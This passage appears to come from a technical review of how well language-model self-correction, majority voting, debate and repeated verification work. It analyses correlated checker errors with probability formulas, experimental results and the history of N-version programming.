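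With majority voting, GuidedSampling averaged 35.9%, compared with 32.8% for ordinary sampling. It did worse than ordinary sampling when the model had few useful ideas. Qwen2.5-3B, which named only 1.13 distinct ideas per programming task, scored lower with GuidedSampling than with ordinary sampling, but scored higher when given Llama-3.2-3B's ideas. GuidedSampling also did worse on everyday-knowledge questions, where it's hard to say what a method would be.

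Fang and colleagues tested GuidedSampling on two larger models and three tasks: the Game of 24, predicting the products of chemical reactions, and writing tests for code. With both models and on every task, it found slightly more of the possible types of solution than ordinary sampling at the same temperature, but the quality of the answers was lower. On the Game of 24, for instance, it raised the share of solution types that Qwen3-8B found from 61.8% to 63.8% but lowered the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 92.4%.

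Their own procedure steers the model partway through its reasoning. The model gives a provisional answer at each stage, and the procedure keeps the partial solutions whose provisional answers look confident and differ from one another. This raised coverage on the same puzzles to 69.1%, with 94.5% accuracy. Ordinary sampling covered less even with the same number of tokens, which allowed 29 samples instead of 16. Extra variety can therefore be worth the extra tokens when a user wants many valid solutions, which is a different aim from checking a single answer.

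### When a second approach pays

Lee and colleagues tested the benefit more directly. They had GPT-5.2 write plans for different approaches to each problem and gave the plans to three weaker models. They then compared equal-sized sets of solutions. In some sets all the solutions followed one plan, and in others they were split evenly among four plans. The average solution was equally good in both kinds of set. The table shows how often a majority vote was right.

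| Model | 4 solutions, one approach | 4 solutions, four approaches | 16 solutions, one approach | 16 solutions, four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% | 56.6% | 58.1% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% | 45.6% | 45.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 66.0% | 65.2% | 71.6% |

For two of the models, four solutions by four approaches did at least as well as 16 by one. This is strong evidence that varying the approach can make voting more accurate, though the test favoured variety because a much stronger model supplied the plans. When GPT-4o-mini had to come up with its own plans, using four approaches raised its score with 16 solutions only from 67.4% to 69.8%. The solutions in each comparison set also had to follow a single plan. Ordinary self-consistency lets solutions vary, so it might have come closer to the mixed sets.

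The problems were favourable too, since Lee and colleagues kept only those that a small model could solve correctly by at least three approaches. About a third of the MATH training problems and nearly half of a set of olympiad problems passed this filter, but only 9 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K did. The filter removes problems with short solutions, which must partly explain the low GSM8K count, and Liu and colleagues did improve results on GSM8K by switching between prose, programs and equations. But short word problems offer few chances to test whether a different mathematical approach helps.

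Lee and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-4B. One learned to write three solutions using different approaches. The other learned to write out a single approach in three formats: numbered steps, compact equations and a long explanation. The second version is a useful control because it also writes three solutions but doesn't change the method. When asked for a single solution, the two were about equally accurate, at 69.0% and 68.3%.

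The version trained on different approaches did 11.69 points better on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives. To test alternatives it couldn't carry out, Lee and colleagues found 30 problems that GPT-5.4-mini could solve by several approaches and Qwen3-4B could not. There the advantage was 3.50 points (95% confidence interval −0.42 to 7.50) and could be zero, so knowing that another method exists does little good if the model can't carry it out.

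The size of the first gain calls for some caution because it measures the average accuracy of the three solutions. Across all olympiad problems, that average was 67.6% for the version with different approaches and 55.5% for the control. The share of problems with at least one right solution differed much less, at 69.8% and 65.8%. That gap should also have been large if the new approaches had mainly solved problems that the old one couldn't. The control may have lost accuracy because one of its three formats allowed hardly any written reasoning. On the AIME, the control was slightly more likely to have at least one right solution.

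### Whether the same effort does more elsewhere

Procedures that mix several checks usually make more calls than the single-answer baseline they are meant to improve on. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced *CorrectBench*, which covers 11 correction procedures and seven tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The researchers also chained procedures, so that a model might revise its answer using a web search and then review the result on its own. The chains raised accuracy on the two tests where they were tried, but took longer to run.

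This isn't evidence about changing the reasoning method. A search followed by a review can leave the same faulty algebra in place, and two reviews with different names may both check a solution line by line. The longer chains also gave the model another pass, which might have helped even if the second procedure had repeated the first.

On 150 problems from MATH, a plain answer took 791 tokens and was right 68.5% of the time. CoVe, in which the model writes and answers questions that test its first answer, took 2,019 tokens and scored 75.0%. RATT, which uses web search, took 2,185 tokens and scored 78.7%. A vote among two or three plain answers would use about as many tokens as either procedure and so make a fair comparison, but Tie and colleagues didn't include one among their baselines. Extra procedures added little for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model and which already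 scored near the top without them.

One comparison in the benchmark does isolate a cause, which seems to be the outside information that tools provide. In Reflexion, a model writes a comment on its failed attempt and tries again. Without tools, this lowered average scores by 10 to 19 points on five of six tests. With tools, it raised scores on all six by 2 to 8 points.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used better controls to test a related question, whether copies of a model help each other by exchanging their reasoning. Ten copies answered each question and revised their answers twice, and a vote then decided the final answer. In the debate condition, each copy saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the noise condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems, and in the third condition, it saw only its own previous answer. The tests were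 GSM-hard and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting.

| Model and test | One copy, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
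| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Copies that worked alone did better than debating ones in every row, though the difference for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three and a half times as many tokens. Qwen's score rose from 25.6% to 58.8% with debate, but it rose even more in the noise condition, so the rise can't depend on what the other copies wrote about the problem. The noise condition is an imperfect control, since reasoning about another problem may still provide a useful pattern for the arithmetic.

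Plain self-correction also worked surprisingly well for Qwen on GSM-hard. At least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote among them could have scored higher. After the copies revised alone for two rounds, with no instruction to change method, the vote scored 61.0%. The first prompt limited the reasoning to four lines and the later ones didn't, which probably explains some of the gain. But a single copy prompted to work carefully and at greater length reached only 43.5%.

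Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate fails, including conformity and fragility. After debate, up to 85.5% of the copies gave the answer most common among their peers, but this measure of conformity seems to include copies that held that answer all along. The highest rate comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where about 87% of the copies agreed before seeing each other's work. The evidence for fragility is stronger. On GSM-hard, copies of Ministral that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' work.

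The third failure is that the vote can discard a right answer that some copy has found. For Ministral on GSM-hard, at least one copy finished with the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. On MMLU-Hard, such gaps were larger when the copies worked alone than when they debated (21.0 points against 13.7 for Qwen), because ten independent copies choosing among four options will often include one that is right.

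The advantage of working alone also depends on the settings. At a higher temperature, Qwen scored 60.0% working alone on MMLU-Hard and 61.7% with debate. All the copies had the same weights and prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about debate between copies assigned to different methods. It does suggest that such copies should finish their work before they see each other's answers.

### How repaired formatting passes for corrected reasoning

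An early version of the debate experiment on MMLU-Hard made debate look far worse than it was because it limited each reply to 350 tokens. Copies of Ministral that debated scored 26.3 points lower than copies that worked alone. Debate made the replies longer, and by the third round 82.2% of them were cut off before they reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3.3 points.

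The same problem can create an apparent success, because a request to check an unreadable reply gives the model another chance to state its answer. *The Calibration Floor* measures this effect by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = content change + answers recovered − answers lost

The content change includes only questions where the program could read both answers. Recovered answers are correct answers that follow an unreadable first reply, and lost answers are correct first answers followed by an unreadable revision.

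Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and 700 of its first answers are right, 200 are wrong and 100 are unreadable. Revision corrects 10 of the wrong answers and makes 12 of the right ones wrong. It also replaces 60 of the unreadable answers with readable, right ones and makes five right answers unreadable. Accuracy rises by 5.3 points, from 70.0% to 75.3%. But the content change is −0.2 points, because among the answers that were readable both times, revision made two more wrong than it corrected.

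In *The Calibration Floor*, formatting effects were larger than content effects in the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common. Changing the prompts could even turn an apparent loss from revision into an apparent gain, while the content change stayed small. When the models were forced to state an answer in a fixed format from reasoning they had already written, the gap between the total change and the content change shrank by a median of 71% across 14 combinations. In five tests of two much larger models, the content change was exactly zero, although the total gain reached 27.5 points in one test.

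The split has limits. A reply may be unreadable because the model ran out of space before finishing, and completing the work later is a real improvement even if it doesn't correct an error. The remaining 29% of the gap may include changes of that kind. The questions with two readable answers are also a selected group and may be easier than the rest.

Formatting may also have affected *CorrectBench*. Its largest average gains are on GPQA, where the plain answers scored 18.6%. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 91.1% on GSM8K but 9.9% on GPQA. If the benchmark kept the four options, many of the plain answers were probably unreadable or cut short, and part of the reported gain probably came from stating answers properly.

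This error is a particular risk when a model is asked for a second method, because the model usually writes a complete new solution with a new final line. A short review that approves the first answer may leave its formatting unchanged.

### What a fair test would compare

None of these experiments compares all the procedures needed to tell whether changing methods helps. A test that did could give every procedure nine model calls per question and the same token limit, then choose each procedure's final answer by vote.

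| Procedure | Use of the nine calls | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nine separate solutions, with no instruction about method | The value of the extra calls alone |
| Repeated same-method checks | Three solutions, each followed by a check and a revision using its original method | Reviewing, compared with sampling again |
| Reworded prompts | The same, with every request in different words but the method fixed | New wording, compared with identical requests |
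| Changed methods | The same, but each check must use a different method | A new method, compared with new wording |

Researchers most often leave out the third procedure. Without it, a gain from asking for another method could come from any new wording that stops the model from repeating its last reply. Lee and colleagues' training experiment includes this kind of control, but it compares ways of writing several solutions rather than ways of checking one. The vote matters because the approaches being compared can otherwise use very different numbers of calls. Bilal and colleagues, for example, used 104 calls for refinement and eight for sampling.

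A judge that doesn't know which procedure produced a solution should confirm that the methods changed in the fourth procedure and stayed the same in the second and third. If a model averages the two speeds in all four, the results can't show whether changing methods helps. The researchers should also use separate attempts beforehand to find out which methods the model can carry out on each problem. They could then report results separately for problems with a usable alternative. Choosing the best number of methods after seeing the scores, as Handa and colleagues did for their main results, would favour the procedure with more settings to adjust.

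For each procedure, the report should give the number of wrong answers corrected and right answers made wrong, and count unreadable replies separately. Models should have enough tokens to finish their reasoning under every procedure. The token count should include the earlier solutions that a model has to read, since these made up most of the tokens used in debate.

Many of the gains in this section are only a few percentage points, so the test would need a large set of problems. Suppose that on 100 of 1,000 problems, one procedure is right and the other is wrong. If the same procedure is right on 65 of those 100, it leads by three percentage points, and chance would rarely produce such a split. With only 100 problems in total, the same rates would leave about 10 on which the procedures differ, and one would be right on six or seven of them, which often happens by chance.

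## How much repeated checks are worth when they fail together

A user can have a model check the same answer several times and keep it only if every check accepts it. This works very well if each check has an independent chance of catching an error. But a model that wrongly averages 30 and 60 km/h to verify an answer of 45 km/h may repeat that mistake in every check, and then ten approvals provide no more evidence than one. Most cases fall between these extremes, and basic probability is enough to calculate how much the extra checks help.

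### Two checks, with and without correlation

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. A check accepts all the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports a similar rate of false acceptance, 33.6%, for a language model that checked answers to MATH-500, though that model also rejected 16.2% of the right answers. After one check, 500 right answers and 150 wrong ones remain, so an accepted answer is right 76.9% of the time.

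If a second check is independent of the first, it accepts 30% of the 150 remaining wrong answers, or 45. Of the 545 answers then accepted, 500 are right, or 91.7%.

Checks that tend to miss the same errors need an extra term, the covariance:

P(both accept a wrong answer) = p₁p₂ + covariance

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of false acceptance. The covariance is zero for independent checks and positive if they accept the same wrong answers more often than chance would give. The error correlation ρ expresses it on a scale where 1 means that two equally strict checks always give a wrong answer the same verdict:

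covariance = ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both rates are 0.3 and the correlation is also 0.3, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. Both checks therefore accept a wrong answer with probability 0.09 + 0.063 = 0.153, compared with 0.09 if they were independent. Of the 500 wrong answers, about 76 remain instead of 45, and an accepted answer is right 86.7% of the time.

The second check now accepts 51% of the errors that got past the first (0.153/0.3), although it accepts only 30% of errors overall. If the covariance were negative, the second check would accept fewer than 30% of the errors the first one missed, and the pair would catch more errors than two independent checks.

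### Why each further check adds less

Checks can be correlated even if no check influences another. Suppose the checker has a 5% chance of accepting each of 250 of the 500 wrong answers, and a 55% chance of accepting each of the other 250, which are harder to catch. The average is still 30%, so one check accepts about 150 wrong answers, but about 138 of them are from the harder group. A second check of those 150 therefore accepts about 76, the same number as with a correlation of 0.3.

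Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, extends this reasoning to any number of checks. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, so it passes k checks with probability αᵏ. Let mₖ be the average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers, and p₀ the share of answers that were right at the start. If the checks accept every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

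rₖ = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)mₖ)

The covariance between two checks equals the variance of α, so the correlation is zero only if the checker finds every error equally hard to catch. Han describes the spread of α with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average then becomes a simple product:

mₖ = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

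With a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63, the average false acceptance rate and the correlation between checks are both 0.3. Each factor in the product is the chance that the next check accepts an error that has passed all the earlier ones. The table lists Han's percentages of correct answers first, and its last two columns come from the same formula.

| Checks | Right, if independent | Right, with correlation 0.3 | Surviving errors the last check accepts | Independent checks that would do as well |
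|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% | 3.3 |

Someone who assumed the checks were independent would expect ten of them to leave about six wrong answers per million accepted. The actual figure would be about 18,000 per million, roughly 3,000 times as many.

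Some errors may pass however many checks there are. For example, one of the Nemotron system's flawed practice proofs received a perfect score in all 24 judgments. If 10% of the errors always pass, 50 of the 500 wrong answers will remain, and the share of right answers can't rise above 500/550, or 90.9%. This ceiling also depends on the solver. A model that starts with 900 right answers out of 1,000 would have only ten such errors, and its ceiling would be 98.9%.

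The model assumes that the verdicts on any one wrong answer are independent and have the same chance of being "accept". This assumption fits repeated samples from one checker better than a mixture of different checkers. The model uses a beta distribution for convenience, and real errors may not follow it.

Han tested the model only on synthetic data. In one test, Han simulated eight verdicts on each of 4,000 errors, fitted the curve to them and predicted that 95.4% of accepted answers would be right after five checks. The true figure in the simulation was 95.3%. Because the simulated errors followed the model's own assumptions, the close match shows that the fitting procedure works, but not that real checkers behave this way.

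### When more checks do harm

Real checkers also reject some right answers, and each further check may reject more. Han's second example keeps the errors the same, but the checker accepts only 67% of right answers on average. The table applies Han's rates to 500 right and 500 wrong answers.

| Checks | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
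| 2 | 231 | 76 | 75.1% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% |

Another check improves accuracy among accepted answers only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining right answers than of the remaining wrong ones. In this example, the sixth check accepts about 76% of the remaining right answers and 78% of the wrong ones, so accuracy starts to fall. This happens because a small group of errors is almost certain to pass each check, while few right answers are. Accuracy peaks after five checks, but by then the procedure has rejected 82% of the right answers. That loss would matter more than the later fall in accuracy to a user who needs an answer to every question.

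A system can reduce that loss by generating new answers until one passes. Han suggests that false rejections would then cost only extra attempts, not accuracy, but this seems wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often such a system returns a right answer if it can keep trying:

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

In this formula, p is the solver's accuracy on the question, and T and F are the shares of right and wrong answers that the checker accepts. A lower T reduces the result. With p = 0.5 and a single check from Han's example, retrying returns a right answer 69% of the time. A checker that accepted every right answer would raise this to 77%.

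Requiring every check to accept is only one possible rule, and a majority of checks could decide instead. Iyengar proves that, for such a system, a majority of k checks does worse than a single check exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

Voting does harm if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Iyengar tested this on published verdicts from eight language models that had judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B. Each call went to one of the eight at random.

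On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised false acceptance from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.052) and acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% (1.026). The system's final accuracy hardly changed. One reason is that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, only about 14% would have been accepted by six or more.

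Nine calls did help on GPQA's science questions. They reduced false acceptance by a quarter, raised acceptance of right answers by 7%, and improved final accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on how many answers the judges could choose from. Extra votes can therefore be worthwhile, but only on questions where most judges reject most wrong answers.

Samanta and colleagues tried revising an answer when at least one, a majority, or all of its nine verdicts were "wrong". Under every rule, their self-correction loop changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

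### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much dependence reduces the value of a group of votes. If k votes have an average error correlation of ρ, then

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey research, where Leslie Kish used it for people sampled in clusters, such as neighbours, who tend to give similar answers. An average over k correlated votes varies as much as an average over a smaller, "effective" number of independent votes. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but can't exceed it.

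*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

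All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one pair. All nine agreed on 319 pairs, and their shared answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. A majority vote scored 72.0%, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 points.

People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the result was similar on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the nine models were worth 1.99 votes. A more important limit for self-correction is that the models answered questions rather than checking given answers. The results show that different models make similar mistakes, and nine checks by one model could well be worth less than one check by each of nine models.

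Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger dependence among newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench comparisons, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.41 independent votes. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

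A higher effective number of votes doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies scored 93.3% with far fewer effective votes. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a trained system that combined nine views from several verifiers even did worse than the best single verifier, scoring 52.3% against 59.3%, because the weak verifiers diluted the strong one. Combining three training runs of one verifier gained only 1.2 points over the best single verifier.

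The effective number is also an average over all questions. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that it can miss the value of a check that helps mainly in a small, identifiable set of cases. A program that rarely changes the verdict may still be useful if it settles the votes that split three to two.

Checking one answer repeatedly is also different from checking several answers to one question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied groups of eight answers that a small model gave to the same mathematics problem. A rule-based checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight verdicts worth only 1.70 independent ones. Some of this correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems, but it suggests that generating new answers doesn't always avoid a checker's weaknesses.

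### Simulated and measured gains from less dependent checks

Simulations can isolate the effect of dependence between checks because researchers set how dependent the checks are. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated five checks that were each wrong about 36% of the time. When the checks were independent, a majority vote raised balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, from 64.2% for a single check to 75.2%. This gain fell from 11.0 points to 6.0 when the other four checks copied the first in half the cases, and it disappeared when they copied it in every case.

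Independent checks don't help, however, if each one is usually wrong. When each simulated check was wrong 65% of the time, the vote lowered balanced accuracy from 35.9% to 23.6%.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, simulated a checker that approved anything within a blind region covering 70% of the possible questions. Alone, it accepted 76% of wrong answers. Four checkers with independent blind regions accepted 40% when any one checker could reject an answer. The blind regions alone would have let through 0.7⁴, or about 24%, and most of the rest were wrong answers that the checkers happened to approve outside those regions. This improvement depends on finding four checkers with unrelated blind spots, which results from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues suggest is hard.

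Rajput and colleagues also measured false acceptance in real models, though not the effect of combining them. GPT-4o-mini checked school word problems answered by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from the model with 14 billion. A better solver's remaining errors seem more convincing, so a user can't assume a checker's false acceptance rate will stay at 30% when the solver changes.

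On hard competition problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of a Qwen model's wrong answers. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must also have rejected about 15% of the right ones.

Hu and colleagues' measurements on real checkers agree with their simulation. On their scale, the overlap in errors was 0.78 between repeated calls to one model, 0.54 between variants in one family and 0.32 between families. Voting reached a balanced accuracy of 80.2% with checkers that had little dependence and 72.2% with checkers that shared a cause of error. Part of that difference could be because the individual checkers were better.

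The same problem affects comparisons between a repeated review and a review by another model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on the planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*. Two fresh-context reviews by the model that had produced the work (Claude Opus 4.6, according to the run logs) found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than from using two different models.

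*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem. In three of twelve cases, its Gemini checker approved an attempt that its GPT checker rejected, once calling a solution "mathematically rigorous, complete". The system accepted none of the three attempts because the checkers disagreed. But only the Gemini checker approved anything in the twelve cases, so a checker that rejected every proof would have had the same record as GPT's.

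### Measuring the correlation on a model's own errors

Two verdicts on each of a model's wrong answers are enough to estimate the correlation between its checks. Han's procedure starts with questions whose answers are known and collects the ones the model gets wrong. The checker then judges each wrong answer twice, in separate samples. If m₁ is the share of verdicts that accept and m₂ the share of wrong answers accepted both times, the estimate is

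ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

Suppose there are 200 wrong answers, and the checker accepts 60 of them in each of two rounds and 31 in both. Independent checks would accept about 18 in both. The share accepted in each round, m₁, is 0.3, and the share accepted in both, m₂, is 0.155, so the correlation between rounds, ρ, is (0.155 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 0.31. With only 200 errors, this estimate of ρ could easily be off by 0.1.

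A test of repeated checks must use the solver's own wrong answers. The models Jin and colleagues tested accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models, so planted errors or errors from other models could make the checks look better than they are.

Two verdicts per error give little information about the ceiling. In Han's simulations, even five could hardly distinguish a case where 10% of errors always pass, which has a ceiling of 91%, from one where those errors pass 97% of the time, which has no ceiling. The difference was clear with 50 verdicts per error.

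The same data can help a user choose between repeating a check and changing its method. In the example, the first check accepted 60 wrong answers, and repeating it would still accept 31 of them. A check by substitution would be a better second check if it accepted fewer than 31 of the 60 and didn't reject more right answers, even if it were less accurate overall. An independent check that accepts half of all wrong answers would accept about 30 of the 60, so it would catch about as many as repeating the first check, which accepts only 30% of all wrong answers.

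Rewording the prompt alone probably won't reduce the correlation much. When Kohli reworded the prompt, the nine models were worth 2.17 votes instead of 2.18. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. Hossain and colleagues had five small models judge pairs of responses either by comparing them directly or by rating each one first. On RewardBench, judges that used the same procedure shared no more errors than judges that used different ones. The two procedures differ in more than wording, so changing the procedure may not reduce shared errors either.

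Checking with a different method can help more than repeating the same one, but it doesn't make the checks independent. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, prose, programs and equations all failed on the same word problem nearly five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The experiment used these methods to solve problems, not to check finished answers. To find out whether substitution or decomposition catches errors that a same-method check misses, researchers would have to run both kinds of check on the same wrong answers and count how many pass both.

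## What counts as an independent check

Counting the wrong answers that pass two checks measures independence in a statistician's sense. But people who ask for an independent check may instead want a different method, a different checker, or a test that the answer could have failed. These are separate requirements:

- Statistical independence: the check is no more likely to go wrong on questions the solver got wrong than on the others.
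- Procedural independence: the check uses different steps, different knowledge or a different model.
- Evidential independence: the check consults something that could have come out against the answer.

A check can meet any one of these definitions and fail the other two. Suppose a model rereads its own long proof, can't follow the steps, and accepts or rejects the proof at random. The check is wrong half the time whether or not the proof is correct, so it is statistically independent but worthless.

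Suppose a checker is given the wrong answer of 45 km/h for the car trip. It divides the 120 km by 45 km/h to get 2 hours 40 minutes, multiplies that time by 45 km/h, and reports that the distance is correct. These steps differ from the ones that produced the answer, but any speed would pass this check.

Suppose a model takes a wrong date from a web page, repeats the search and finds the same date on a second page. The second page could have contradicted the model's answer. But the model used the same procedure twice, and if one page's author copied the date from the other page, both are wrong.

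Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said is true. The extra copies are not an independent check, because they all come from the same press and could not have disagreed.

### Programs from separate teams

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Its supporters expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes.

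Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

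The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs written far apart also failed together. One from Virginia and one from California did so 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

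Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. To find out whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them and test whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

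The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming disputed it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Extra versions can still help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some single programs.

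N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because of its cost. Now that language models write programs cheaply, people have started to experiment with it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

### Why separate work fails together

A programmer who has never met another programmer can still find the same inputs hard. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this into a formula. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random, with no contact between them, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

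P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so two such programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins, each of which lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% that independence predicts. The gap can be much wider when failures are rare. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, programs fail on 0.58% of inputs on average, and two programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate that independence predicts.

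The same reasoning applies to repeated samples from a language model, and Han's formula for repeated checks has the same variance term. Samples from separate fresh contexts are independent on any single question, but across a set of questions they tend to fail on the same ones.

### What different methods can add

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all draw on the same mixture of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when a manager makes the teams use different ones. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and

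P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so different methods can in principle fail together less often than independent ones.

Suppose half of a set of questions involve large numbers and half involve an unknown quantity. Prose reasoning fails on 30% of the large-number questions and 10% of the unknown-quantity questions, while programs fail on 10% and 30%. Each method fails on 20% overall. Two prose solutions both fail on (0.09 + 0.01)/2, or 5%, of the questions. A prose solution and a program both fail on 3%, which is lower than the 4% expected if their failures were independent.

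Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between failures of the anti-missile programs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, reasoning in prose, programs and equations also tended to fail on the same problems. Littlewood and Miller did find a negative correlation in an experiment with planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment rather contrived.

Adding a weak second method because it is different can work out worse than repeating a good one, even when the two methods' failures have low correlation. Suppose half the questions have large numbers and half have an unknown. A strong method fails on 2% of the first type and 10% of the second, and a weak method fails on 40% and 20%. The two fail together on 1.4% of questions, less than the 1.8% expected from independent methods, but two attempts with the strong method fail together on only 0.52%. Littlewood and colleagues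 warn about this trade-off between reliability and difference, and add that engineers rarely know enough about their methods to calculate it.

### Whether another model qualifies

A model from another company has different weights and probably somewhat different training data, so it meets the procedural definition fairly well. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether it also meets the statistical definition. They used published answers from two leaderboards, one covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other covering 349 models and 12,032 questions.

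When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more than others, but accuracy mattered more. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 2 points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

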